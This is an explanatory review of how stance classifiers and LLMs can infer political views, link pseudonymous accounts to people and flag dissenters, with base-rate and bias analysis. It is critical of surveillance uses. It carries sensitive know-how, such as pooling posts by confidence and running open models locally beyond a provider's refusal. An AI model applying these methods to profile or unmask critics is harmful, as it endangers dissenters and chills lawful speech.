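# Using text classifiers to find political dissent on social media: surveillance risks and the chilling effect on speech

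## What it means to classify opinions and watch the people who hold them

A text classifier is software that assigns a piece of text to one of several categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media companies use them to find hate speech. The same kind of software can sort posts by political position, so governments, police forces, universities and employers could use it to find people who disagree with them. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text, have made this sorting easier because they can classify posts from a plain instruction, without task-specific examples. Critics worry that institutions will use these tools to find and punish opponents, and that people who expect this will stop voicing their opinions.

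### Sentiment, stance and political alignment

In this invented example, a law called the Assembly Act requires anyone who organises a demonstration to register with the police, and a social media user posts: "What a wonderful evening! The court has thrown out the Assembly Act. And I've voted for this government three times."

A social media post can be happy in tone and hostile to the Assembly Act, even though its writer supports the government that passed the act. Software that correctly identifies the post's tone, its position on the act, or the writer's political allegiance may be no use for identifying the other two.

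Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. Stance is the position a text takes for or against a named target, such as a law or a leader. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. Its example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful in tone but against Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a clear position with no emotional cue. An enthusiast could have written it, or a dejected progressive who thinks Biden is the least bad option.

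Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, a survey of the field, write the two tasks as functions:

Sentiment(T) = {positive, negative, neutral}

Stance(T, U | G) = {favour, against, none}

Basic sentiment analysis requires only the text of a post. Stance detection also requires a target that somebody has chosen in advance, and it can use facts about the user who posted the text, such as a profile description or a network of contacts. The text need not mention the target. In an example from *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a tweeter who predicts that Mitt Romney will be a terrible president probably favours Barack Obama.

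A tweet's tone is a poor indicator of its position. Aldayel and Magdy studied 4,063 tweets on five contentious topics, which people had labelled for both sentiment and stance. The association between the two labels was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). On atheism, 60% of the tweets were positive in tone, while 63% opposed it. On whether climate change is a real concern, half were negative in tone, while 59% agreed that it is. An official who searched for negative posts about climate change would find many from people who consider it a real concern.

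Political alignment is a person's general side in politics, which an observer infers from many texts or other traces. *Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) lists the usual traces as the hashtags people use, the left-wing or right-wing outlets they link to, the politicians they follow and the accounts they retweet. People can leave all of these without stating an opinion. Burnham excludes such inferences from stance detection because a document that never discusses parties does not express a party affiliation. Aldayel and Magdy, however, describe research that predicts users' views on topics they have never discussed, or on events that have not yet happened, so a system of this kind could attribute opposition to someone who has expressed none.

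### Dissent depends on who is watching

Dissent means lawful expression of disagreement with the institution that is watching, or with a position it favours, so what counts as dissent depends on who is watching. To the government in the example, the post about the Assembly Act is dissent, even though a loyal voter wrote it. To an opposition party that fought the Act, the same post is agreement, although its last sentence is awkward for the party. A university whose leaders had lobbied for the Act would also see the post as dissent.

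Finding dissenters requires no separate technology. The operator names the target and decides which label deserves attention. A ministry looking for the Act's critics reads the posts labelled "against". If the next government opposes the Act, its officials can run the same software over the same posts and read the ones labelled "favour".

### From a post to a person

A classifier is one part of a monitoring system and does not identify anyone by itself. The system also includes data collection, the matching of accounts to identities, human review and any action that follows.

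The operator first collects posts, as researchers do. For *DimStance*, a multilingual dataset for stance analysis, Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered Chinese posts from Threads using a list of keywords about environmental protection, and sampled posts about Nigeria's 2023 elections from X.

Most of what people post has nothing to do with the Assembly Act, so the operator next filters by topic, with keywords or another classifier. Widening the filter to catch allusions and slang also admits posts that even people cannot label consistently. Burnham examined tweets and sentences from congressional newsletters that human coders had labelled for approval of Trump. The coders disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and 34.0% of those that did not.

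The classifier then scores stance, but the correct label can depend on knowledge that isn't in the post. Burnham points to two tweets in a standard dataset that both backed Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that Trump had quarrelled with. Human labellers marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the quarrel.

A single post is weak evidence, so the operator combines the scores for each account, perhaps over months. The result is a claim about a person rather than about texts, and some researchers deliberately avoid making one. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) gave models background information about users to help them interpret ambiguous tweets, but evaluated only the stance of each tweet and built no user profiles. It also acknowledges that users had not explicitly consented to having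 their beliefs inferred. Building profiles would have been a small additional step technically.

To watch the person behind an account, the operator still has to identify them. Many people post under their own names. For the rest, the operator needs deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account. Writing style is one possible link. *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) notes that the stylistic analysis that helps historians work out where old texts came from could also endanger the anonymity of political dissenters.

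A human reviewer receives a flag, an output that marks a post or a person for attention. The reviewer may dismiss it, open a file or pass it to someone with the power to question, expel or sack. *SICI* (2026), a study of what makes posts hard for LLMs to classify, recommends that systems in sensitive settings report their uncertainty, allow human review and avoid inferring personal beliefs from sparse or indirect text. The protection that review gives depends on how many flags each reviewer must handle and what else the reviewer can see.

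Review also used to be the expensive step. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might abuse AI, existing systems could already gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian regimes found it too expensive to use the data efficiently. AI would help them decide whom to look at and bring selected material to human agents. On that account, automation matters even if it doesn't replace those agents, because it reduces how much they have to review.

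### Counting opinions and naming people

Many people, including pollsters, journalists and the officials who drafted the Assembly Act, have good reasons to measure opinion on it. They want to know what percentage of people hold each view, which they can learn without a list of names.

Text quantification means estimating the share of each category in a whole collection of documents, rather than labelling each document correctly. Some methods, such as the one described in *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015), do this without having software label individual documents. People hand-label a sample of texts, which shows how often each pattern of words S occurs among texts that express each opinion D, written P(S|D). The researchers then count how often each pattern occurs in the full collection, P(S), and solve the equation P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D) for P(D), the distribution of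 opinion. They note that individual classification is no longer possible with this method.

The dominant approach, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), is to train a classifier, apply it to every document and aggregate the results. Anyone who stores the result for each document with the account name also has a list of opponents.

The list will be much worse than the percentage. Suppose 1,000 people each post once about the Assembly Act and 300 of them oppose it. A classifier catches 240 of the opponents, misses 60, and wrongly marks 60 of the other 700 as opponents. The total comes to 300, so the estimate of 30% opposition is exactly right. Yet one in five of the people on the list does not oppose the Act. Errors can cancel in a count, but they cannot cancel for the person who gets the visit. (Real errors rarely balance so neatly, which is why quantification methods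 include corrections for misclassification.)

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) warns that a system often has very little relevant information about any one person, so it relies on data from groups and may attribute the majority's preferences to someone who does not share them. *TruthStance* (2026), which presents a dataset of conversations on the platform Truth Social, asks researchers to report findings for groups or populations and to avoid drawing conclusions about individuals.

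### How the worry entered AI research

Hovy and Spruit observed in 2016 that text classification could serve censorship. Five years later, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, catalogued 21 risks. Section 2.4.5, on illegitimate surveillance and censorship, connects language models to dissent. It opens with a fictitious user who asks a model to mark any criticism of the government in a text, and the model complies.

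They argue that sifting large collections of personal data once took millions of human analysts, but language models can yield accurate classifiers from only a few training samples. Somebody could use such classifiers to find "political dissent at scale", which would cut the cost of identifying dissenters and of targeted censorship. More surveillance could then strengthen chilling effects, because people who expect to be watched censor themselves.

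Weidinger and colleagues cited content moderation as evidence that the technology was ready, since language models were proactively detecting up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the figure leaves out hate speech the networks missed, and because hate speech is a different target from disagreement with a policy. However, the team classed this risk as "anticipated" rather than "observed", and called for further analysis of how likely it was and in what circumstances it would become a significant concern.

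The part of the argument about low cost has held up well. Burnham reported in 2023 that a conventional classifier needed at least 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples for each topic, whereas newer methods, including LLMs, could label documents without task-specific training. An operator who wants to switch from classifying opinions on the Assembly Act to opinions on a tax or a war no longer has to pay people to label a new set of posts, though the accuracy of the classifier's labels still has to be tested.

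Researchers who build stance tools now commonly state the risk themselves. DimStance, for example, contains 7,365 texts in five languages, and human raters scored the attitude toward each target in them by how negative or positive it was and how calm or agitated. One of the most frequent targets in the Nigerian Pidgin posts is INEC, the country's electoral commission, whose average score is 1.85 on the first scale, where 1 is highly negative and 5 is neutral. In the DimStance ethics statement, Becker and colleagues write that stance detection can identify people who oppose certain government policies, and that others can use this information to persecute them unfairly. They also point out that human labels record perceived stance, which may differ from what the speaker thinks. They argue that the two tend to agree in the aggregate, but that anyone who makes decisions about individuals should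 be careful, especially when the stakes are high.

They also prohibit any commercial or government use of the data. Because the datasets are public, the ban depends on the good faith of whoever downloads them. One member of the team acknowledges support from the criminal police office of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The acknowledgement gives no detail and doesn't indicate that police use the data, but it does show that research and policing are not entirely separate.

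Similar language appears across the field. Mohammad, a co-author of DimStance, had listed detecting stance towards governing authorities "to persecute dissidents" among inappropriate uses. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) mentions the suppression of critics. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), a competition on posts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, discourages surveillance uses and warns against treating a predicted alignment as a reliable indicator of an individual's beliefs. These statements are good evidence of how specialists think their tools could be misused. Evidence that anyone has misused them has to come from procurement records, leaked documents and court files.

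### Watching and silence

Self-censorship means withholding or softening what one would otherwise say. A chilling effect is self-censorship of lawful speech that results from fear of being watched, judged or punished. The phrase comes from American law, and one of the cases that established it, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), involved a list of names. A US statute required the post office to hold foreign mail that officials deemed "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee specifically asked for it. The statute did not ban any reading matter, but the Supreme Court struck it down because having to make such a request was likely to deter people.

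Claims about AI and self-censorship have grown more confident since 2021. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian practices, states that surveillance technologies already "contribute to self-censorship, limited political engagement, and reduced pluralism". This causal claim is hard to test because researchers can't observe the posts people decided not to write. People also post less for other reasons, such as boredom, a change of platform or a quarrel with friends.

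A person who believes that the police can read every post may stop posting even if the classifier is very inaccurate. An accurate system that nobody knows about, on the other hand, may find thousands of critics and deter none of them until the first arrests. It therefore takes separate evidence to establish whether an institution can find dissenters this way and whether people speak less when they think it is watching.

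## Tests of how well software infers political views and identities

Most of the evidence on whether software can find dissenters comes from benchmarks. Researchers gather posts whose correct labels they already know, run the software without giving it the labels, and count its mistakes. Few of these tests closely resemble a ministry's search for its critics, so how well their results apply to such a search depends on whose posts the researchers used and what the software had to find.

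### Learning stance from labelled posts

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) was the first competition on detecting stance in tweets. Its dataset contains 4,870 English tweets about six targets familiar to Americans, among them Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the legalisation of abortion. The organisers found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #HillNo, then deleted those hashtags so that the software couldn't use them to identify the stance. At least eight people labelled each tweet. The organisers kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its labellers agreed, which left out many posts that people find hard to interpret and that a monitoring system would still have to deal with.

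Nineteen teams built classifiers for five of the targets. The software could learn from 2,914 labelled tweets which words and phrases tend to go with each position, and the organisers then tested it on another 1,249.

To compare the entries, the organisers used F1, a score that most of the later studies described here also use. It combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really express the sought view) with recall (the share of posts expressing that view that the software flags):

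F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the invented Assembly Act example, the classifier flagged 300 people, including 240 of the 300 actual opponents. Its precision and recall are both 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8. If it had flagged all 1,000 people, its recall would have been perfect, but its precision would have dropped to 0.3 and its F1 to 0.46.

F1 therefore doesn't reward flagging everyone, but it weights missed opponents and false accusations equally. A system that finds half the opponents and falsely accuses nobody scores 0.67. A system that finds every opponent but also flags an equal number of people who aren't opponents gets the same score, although living under it would be very different.

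In the 2016 competition, the final score was the average of the F1 for "favour" and the F1 for "against", on a scale from 0 to 100. The best team scored 67.82. A simple classifier built by the organisers, using only short sequences of words and letters, scored 68.98, higher than any team. A program that ignored the content of the tweets and gave every tweet about a target that target's most common label would have scored 65.22. The gap was wider on individual targets (on abortion, 40.30 for that program and 66.42 for the organisers' classifier), but the overall figure shows that a fairly high score can be weak evidence that a classifier can infer views when most posts take the same side.

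For tweets about Trump, the organisers supplied no labelled examples. Nine teams tried, and the best managed only 56.28.

### What likes and follows reveal

The number of papers on stance detection rose sharply starting in 2016, which Aldayel and Magdy link in their survey to the release of this dataset. For their earlier paper, *Your Stance is Exposed!* (2019), they collected other Twitter activity by the people who had written the tweets and tested whether a classifier could infer a tweet's stance without using its text.

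A classifier that did not read a person's tweets could infer their views about as well as one that did. Using the text of the tweets, the classifier scored 69.80. It scored 71.39 using a list of the accounts each person followed, and 71.25 using the accounts and websites that appeared in tweets they had liked. On atheism, for example, following Stephen Fry or Richard Dawkins was among the strongest signs of a favourable view. The accounts a person followed, liked and interacted with overlapped by no more than about 20%, so somebody who cleared their likes would still leave plenty of evidence.

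These figures come from a version of the classifier that had to choose between "favour" and "against", so it assigned a position to every author whose tweet expressed none. When Aldayel and Magdy allowed "none" as an answer, the score fell to 62.94 for likes and 61.96 for follows, well below the 68.48 for text.

They suggest that the method could expose silent users, who follow and like but never post. Their own test supports this only indirectly, because everyone in it had tweeted about the topic. They also describe an earlier study that offers more direct evidence. It used people's interactions on Twitter to predict their attitude to Muslims after the 2015 Paris attacks, with 88% accuracy, even when they had never discussed Muslims before.

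### Classifying new topics without labelled examples

LLMs don't need labelled examples of a new subject because they learned during training which arguments, slogans and public figures go with each political side.

In *StanceEval 2026*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) report on a competition they ran to test how well software infers views from Arabic tweets. The labelled training tweets were about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment, while the test tweets were about women driving, electric cars and a switch to a three-term academic year. The organisers trained conventional classifiers on the labelled tweets as a baseline. On women driving, the best of these scored 0.66, and Qwen 2.5, an LLM with no training for the task, scored 0.74. On the other two subjects, the scores were 0.72 and 0.75 respectively.

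The winning teams scored much higher, with 0.90 on women driving and 0.94 on the other two subjects. The best result for an unlabelled target in 2016 was 0.56 on the same measure, although the languages and topics differ too much for an exact comparison. The winner on women driving combined several commercial LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic. The winner on electric cars and the academic year used open models with at most 31 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). An institution could run models of that size on its own computers, where no AI company could see or refuse the task.

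The tweets about the academic year are the closest thing here to dissent from a policy, since 70% of them opposed the reform. They were often blunt, and Albalawi and colleagues think this may have made the opposition easier to detect.

Some teams also used information that a real operator would lack. The winning team on women driving worked out from the published scores what kinds of mistake its system was making, and adjusted it accordingly. Another high-ranking team used the published number of tweets in each category.

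A more serious problem is that systems attribute opinions to people who have expressed none. The main score averages only the results for "favour" and "against". When the organisers included "none" in the average, the winning score on women driving fell from 0.90 to 0.66. Systems regularly classify news headlines and factual reports about regulations as opinions, so a journalist who covers an unpopular law could be misclassified as having taken a side.

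### Irony and indirect criticism

Many people criticise the powerful indirectly. In the Arabic tweets, writers used lavish praise, religious thanksgiving and mock congratulations to express intense opposition, and conventional classifiers often treated these as sincere. According to Albalawi and colleagues, the most capable LLMs had a clear advantage with such tweets when their instructions covered irony. They based this judgement on looking through the systems' output rather than on a systematic count.

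*SICI* tests four models from 2024 or earlier on tweets from the 2016 competition. It ranks the tweets by how much a reader has to infer, for example because the writer is sarcastic or never names the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly labelled 86% of tweets in a large group that stated their position fairly plainly, and 38% in the most indirect groups.

The models' mistakes also changed with the wording of the tweets. They tended to answer "against" too often for plainly worded tweets and mostly answered "none" for the most indirect ones. None of the fifteen techniques tried fixed this reliably on the hardest tweets. Instructions to look for implied meaning led the model to report opinions that weren't there, while instructions to be cautious made it miss real ones. An operator who wanted to catch veiled criticism with these models would have had to accept more false accusations.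 The Arabic results suggest that newer models have eased that trade-off, but nobody in that competition measured by how much.

How people signal irony also varies from place to place. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerians can signal sarcasm just by switching from standard English into Pidgin. Sarcasm benchmarks built from English-only text do not capture this cue, so good results on them are weak evidence that a classifier can detect sarcasm in Nigerian posts.

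Researchers nonetheless trust LLMs enough to use them on foreign conflicts at scale. For *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) compared several models with human coding, chose OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and used it to label 305,217 comments for stance towards India and towards Pakistan, among other things. The closest earlier study on Reddit, about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, covered around 10,000.

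Their material also shows why stance detection can find critics whom cruder methods would miss. During the fighting of May 2025, the writer of a popular comment in r/india, an India-aligned forum, demanded to know why the government had not evacuated villagers. Software that classified people by the forums they use would have counted this writer as a supporter.

### From single texts to a person's politics

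In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell Republicans from Democrats by their writing, including writing that isn't about politics.

The researchers found 3,511 users on Debate.org who had stated their party: 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. On Reddit, they picked 1,000 commenters from r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats whose comments were popular with other members. They collected up to 100 of each commenter's recent comments from across Reddit, excluding those from the two partisan forums. After cleaning the data, they had 1,992 people left. To check that forum membership was a fair guide to party, they asked five people to guess Reddit users' party from samples of their comments. These judges were right 85% of the time on average.

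The researchers gave the texts to GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model in 2024, and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Each text contained either everything a user had argued in one debate or all of a user's comments in one Reddit forum. Each model had to label each text "Republican" or "Democratic" and give a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The results were modest when the models classified one text at a time. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the two parties, was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. Random guessing would give 0.5. Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. The conventional classifiers that Lee and colleagues trained reached at most 0.612 and 0.579, so GPT-4o did better with no training for the task.

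Combining the guesses about each person made the software much more accurate. If each guess is right 60% of the time and the errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three guesses, 75% with 11, and 85% with 25. Real errors are partly related, because the software will repeatedly misjudge a Democrat with stereotypically Republican hobbies. The true gain is therefore smaller than these figures suggest.

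Using the model's confidence improved the predictions further. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident, but its F1 was above 0.8 where it was most confident. Lee and colleagues compared a simple majority vote across each person's texts with a vote weighted by confidence and a vote that counted only that person's highest-confidence texts. The last method usually worked best. On texts from Reddit's non-political forums, it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.606 per text to 0.799 per person. On Debate.org, where it used only 30% of each person's texts, the gain was smaller, from 0.619 to 0.685.

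Most of what people write doesn't reveal their politics, and including it in the analysis only adds noise. A person can therefore post bland comments for months and still reveal their views in a few others.

Politics was the most revealing subject, with an F1 per person of 0.750 on Debate.org and 0.829 on Reddit. On Debate.org, religion was next at 0.742, while science scored 0.698 and health 0.687. Sport, music, fashion and films were less revealing. The order was similar for both models and on both sites. Subjects tended to be more revealing if people discussed them in language similar to that used for politics, or if many of the same users also discussed politics.

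Some of this "non-political" material was arguably political. The researchers counted every category except "Politics" as general, so an argument about abortion counted as general if it was filed under health, as did one about the minimum wage filed under economics. They repeated the analysis after removing texts that a separate classifier had marked as political, and the model still performed well. Some of the words that helped the model were cultural references such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Others, including "abortion", were about equally common in both parties, which suggests that the model relied on how people used a word as well as on whether they used it.

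The samples make the task easier than it would be for a government. Everyone in them had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and people with weaker or mixed views are presumably harder to place. The software chose between two parties and never had to recognise that someone belonged to neither. Each party made up about half of each sample, whereas real dissenters may be a small minority, which would make a list of suspects much less accurate. Lee and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other languages and political systems. On the other hand, both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

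Even a fully accurate list of one party's supporters would not reliably identify the people who object to a particular law, because party loyalty doesn't rule out disagreement, as with the loyal voter who opposed the Assembly Act.

### Using past posts to interpret new ones

An operator can also use a person's posting history when classifying each new post. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, using posts from politics.com, an old American forum. They studied 257 members whose self-descriptions placed them on the left or the right. Seven LLMs classified the political side of the writers of 200 posts, first without and then with a summary of each writer's other posts.

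The summary raised accuracy from a range of 34% to 42.5% to a range of 53.5% to 74%. xAI's Grok-2 improved the most, from 35.5% to 74%. The summaries didn't need much material. In a related experiment, ten past posts chosen for their political content were enough for 66.2% accuracy, and fifty raised it only to 70.2%.

The models did worse than a coin toss without the summary, perhaps because the instructions allowed them to answer "unknown". That answer presumably counted as a mistake, since every writer was on the left or the right. Some of the improvement with the summary may therefore come from models answering "unknown" less often. The summary also included an inferred political leaning, which the model could repeat. The experiment is better evidence that LLMs can summarize a person's politics from a few posts than that context helps them understand a new post.

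This approach could also be unfair to people who change their minds or disagree with their own side. If the summary puts someone on the left, the software may read an ambiguous post as left-wing whatever its writer meant. The reading also depends on which posts the summary draws on. Khare and colleagues followed 1,560 Reddit users who posted both inside and outside their usual group of communities. The same people opposed the other country somewhat more often when posting outside that group, so a summary based only on those posts would make them look more hostile than they usually are.

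Pooling posts also helps software infer other personal facts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) combines indirect cues from many ordinary posts to infer attributes such as age, income and occupation, with success rates of 86.7% and 84.6% on two benchmarks. The system cites supporting evidence for more than 98% of its predictions. The researchers want to help people find and rewrite the few posts that expose them, but the cited evidence would probably also make a file on someone more convincing to an official.

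### Putting names to pseudonyms

Details such as occupation and age also narrow down who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can identify the people behind anonymous accounts from what they write.

The researchers mostly used people who had already publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they could check the software's answers without unmasking strangers. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn pages, which show their names and careers. The researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the software could match the accounts again. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's history in two and had the software match the halves. They also used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published, and had to check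 those matches by hand.

The software could leave a person unclassified. In the table, recall is the share of people it classified correctly, and precision is the share of its classifications that were correct.

| Task | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of a Hacker News account by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Name an interviewed scientist by searching the web | 33 | 27% | 82% |
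| Find a LinkedIn user's account among 89,000 on Hacker News | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments, at least a year apart | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |

The results vary so much largely because people reveal different amounts about themselves. In the film forums, the researchers used only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, they could match 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An older method that used structured lists of attributes instead of LLMs found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users' accounts at 99% precision.

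The web searches cost $1 to $4 per person. At that price, an institution could use a cheap classifier to flag accounts and then try to identify 1,000 of their owners for $4,000 or less. Lermen and colleagues stress that the software uses the same clues a skilled investigator would and that the main change is the lower cost. They name surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists as one possible use.

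They conclude that "pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online", and that anyone who posts under a lasting username should assume that others can link it to their identity. They expect the risk to grow with every detail a person posts. They acknowledge that their success rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary accounts. They note that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page probably aren't trying to hide, and that two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

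The conclusion is well supported for people who discuss their work and lives under one name for years, but given the 2.8% in the film forums, it is too broad for a careful person who writes about a single subject from a new account. That person still has reason to worry, because a method that finds a small percentage of a large population finds many people.

None of these studies turned a collection of posts into a list of named opponents, a process in which errors would accumulate. If a system correctly inferred the views behind 80% of the accounts it flagged and correctly identified the owners of 90% of them, it would get both right for about 72%, assuming the two kinds of error were unrelated.

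## Who is wrongly flagged, and who bears the errors

If few of the people an institution monitors hold the view it is looking for, most of the people its classifier flags won't hold that view, even if the classifier does well in tests.

### When few people hold the view

Suppose a government watches 10 million accounts and 1% of their owners oppose the Assembly Act. Its classifier flags 80% of the opponents and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 80,000 of the 100,000 opponents, along with 990,000 of the other 9.9 million people. Only about 7% of the people it flags oppose the Act.

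The general formula is:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the watched population that holds the sought view. Recall is r, and f is the share of everyone else that the classifier wrongly flags. When b is small, so few people hold the view that even a modest f produces more false flags than true ones.

The same classifier would get respectable scores on a benchmark with equal numbers of opponents and other people, like the balanced samples of Republicans and Democrats that Lee and colleagues used. Its precision would be 89% and its F1 0.84. It also classifies about 90% of the 10 million accounts correctly, although a program that flagged nobody would classify about 99% of them correctly.

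The table shows what happens when the error rate or the base rate changes. The last column assumes that the police have time to question 20,000 people and pick them at random from the list.

| Share who oppose the Act | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision | Opponents among 20,000 questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 80,000 | 990,000 | 7% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 1% | 80,000 | 99,000 | 45% | 8,900 |
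| 1% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 9,900 | 89% | 17,800 |
| 40% | 10% | 3,200,000 | 600,000 | 84% | 16,800 |

If the police picked 20,000 people at random from the whole population, they would find about 200 opponents. Even the worst list in the table makes their search more than seven times as productive. A precision of 7% is bad for the people on the list, most of whom are wrongly flagged, but it may be good enough for police who don't mind questioning them.

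Reducing the rate of false flags from 10% to 0.1% spares many bystanders, but the police still question just as many people. Actual opponents take the bystanders' places, and the number of opponents questioned rises from about 1,500 to about 17,800. Better accuracy therefore also makes the persecution of real dissenters more effective.

The last row uses the original classifier, whose precision rises to 84% only because more people oppose the Act. An unpopular government therefore gets a more reliable list, although 3.8 million names are far too many to act on.

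An operator can also raise the base rate by narrowing the search. Suppose 500,000 people post about the Act, including all 100,000 of its opponents. If the government runs the original classifier only on those people, it gets 80,000 true flags and 40,000 false ones, a precision of 67%. The narrower search would miss any opponents who never mention the Act, or who allude to it in ways the topic filter doesn't catch.

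The share of people wrongly flagged can also be much higher than the share of posts wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and its errors are unrelated, someone who writes 20 harmless posts has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and someone who writes 100 has a 63% chance. A system that opens a file on a person after a single flag will mostly catch people who post a lot. Requiring several flags reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because real errors tend to repeat for the same person, such as a journalist who covers the Act every week.

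### Unequal errors in stance labels

So far, we have assumed that every bystander has the same chance of a false flag. In practice, the software may make more mistakes about some groups than others (unequal error). Even if the software makes no mistakes, monitoring can discriminate through unequal selection, when an institution watches some groups more closely than others, or through its purpose, when the institution treats people worse because of their views.

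An auditor could judge the same classifier fair or unfair depending on which measure of error they compared across groups. Suppose 20% of students and 2% of pensioners oppose the Act, and the classifier correctly flags 80% of opponents and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in both groups. Students and pensioners who don't oppose the Act then run the same risk of being flagged. But about 67% of flagged students oppose the Act, compared with 14% of flagged pensioners, so an official who trusts all flags equally will be wrong about flagged pensioners far more often.

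Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested whether an author's dialect affects stance labels. They used tweets about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and separate software to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a group of dialects that many African Americans speak. Not all African Americans speak it, and not all of its speakers are African American. The software assigned only 339 of the 20,914 tweets to it. The researchers matched these with an equal number in Standard American English and ran five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Mistral. They then compared how often each model recognised a position that the tweet really took:

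equal opportunity gap = P(correct label | dialect A) − P(correct label | dialect B)

A gap of zero means the model recognises the position equally well in both dialects. The average size of the gap ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 9 for Mistral. According to the paper's abstract, LLMs associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but in the detailed results only one of the five models, FLAN, showed this pattern, and only weakly. With so few tweets, gaps of this size could be largely due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence of dialect bias in stance detection, but it is also too small to rule out such bias.

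Writing style made more difference. Dubreuil and colleagues sorted posts by the length of their words and sentences, a rough measure of how hard they are to read. Mistral was up to 40 percentage points less likely to detect opposition to legalising marijuana when a post used simple language. GPT-3.5 and Llama too often labelled complex posts as opposing gay rights. But all five models were less likely to label very complex posts as opposing Biden. The researchers cite evidence that readability on social media is related to social and economic status, so errors like these could fall more heavily on one class, and which class that is would depend on the topic.

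Models can also misjudge one side of an issue. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets "against", but Zephyr gave that label to only 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen each gave it to 43.9%. All three answered "none" too often. A government that used them to look for opponents of abortion would miss many.

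Kotte tried four versions of the instructions. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its estimate of opposition further, to 37.1%. Letting it reason before answering raised the estimate to 53.9%, the best result for any model, but the same change made Qwen's estimate worse. Kotte suspects social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. Training models to avoid controversy could plausibly produce this bias, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the audit to establish the cause.

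These models erred in the opposite direction from the systems in the Arabic competition, which often attributed opinions to neutral posts. An operator therefore can't know whether a model will flag too many posts or too few without testing it on posts like the ones it will classify. The model may also be more likely to flag one side's posts than the other's.

Language is another possible source of unequal error. For DimStance, Becker and colleagues had software predict human raters' scores on scales from 1 to 9. They measured the typical size of its mistakes using root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Three commercial LLMs that were given a few examples in their instructions made their largest errors in Swahili, at 2.24 to 2.32 points, compared with 1.64 to 1.82 in English.

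LLMs do not always do worse in languages with less training material. In Nigerian Pidgin, the same three models had errors of 1.28 to 1.39, smaller than in English. The topics also differed, with English posts about the environment and Swahili posts about politics, and the human raters disagreed with one another much more about the Swahili posts. Some of the error in Swahili may therefore reflect unreliable labels, but a monitoring system trained on or checked against those labels would have the same problem.

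### Dialect bias in hate-speech detection

The evidence of dialect bias is much stronger for software that detects offensive or hateful language than for stance detection. These are different tasks, since a post can oppose the government politely or support it abusively. Offensive-language detection still matters to dissenters because an institution may search for hostility or threats rather than disagreement, and the results are likely to include angry critics.

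*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that labels in widely used datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same link. They were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American.

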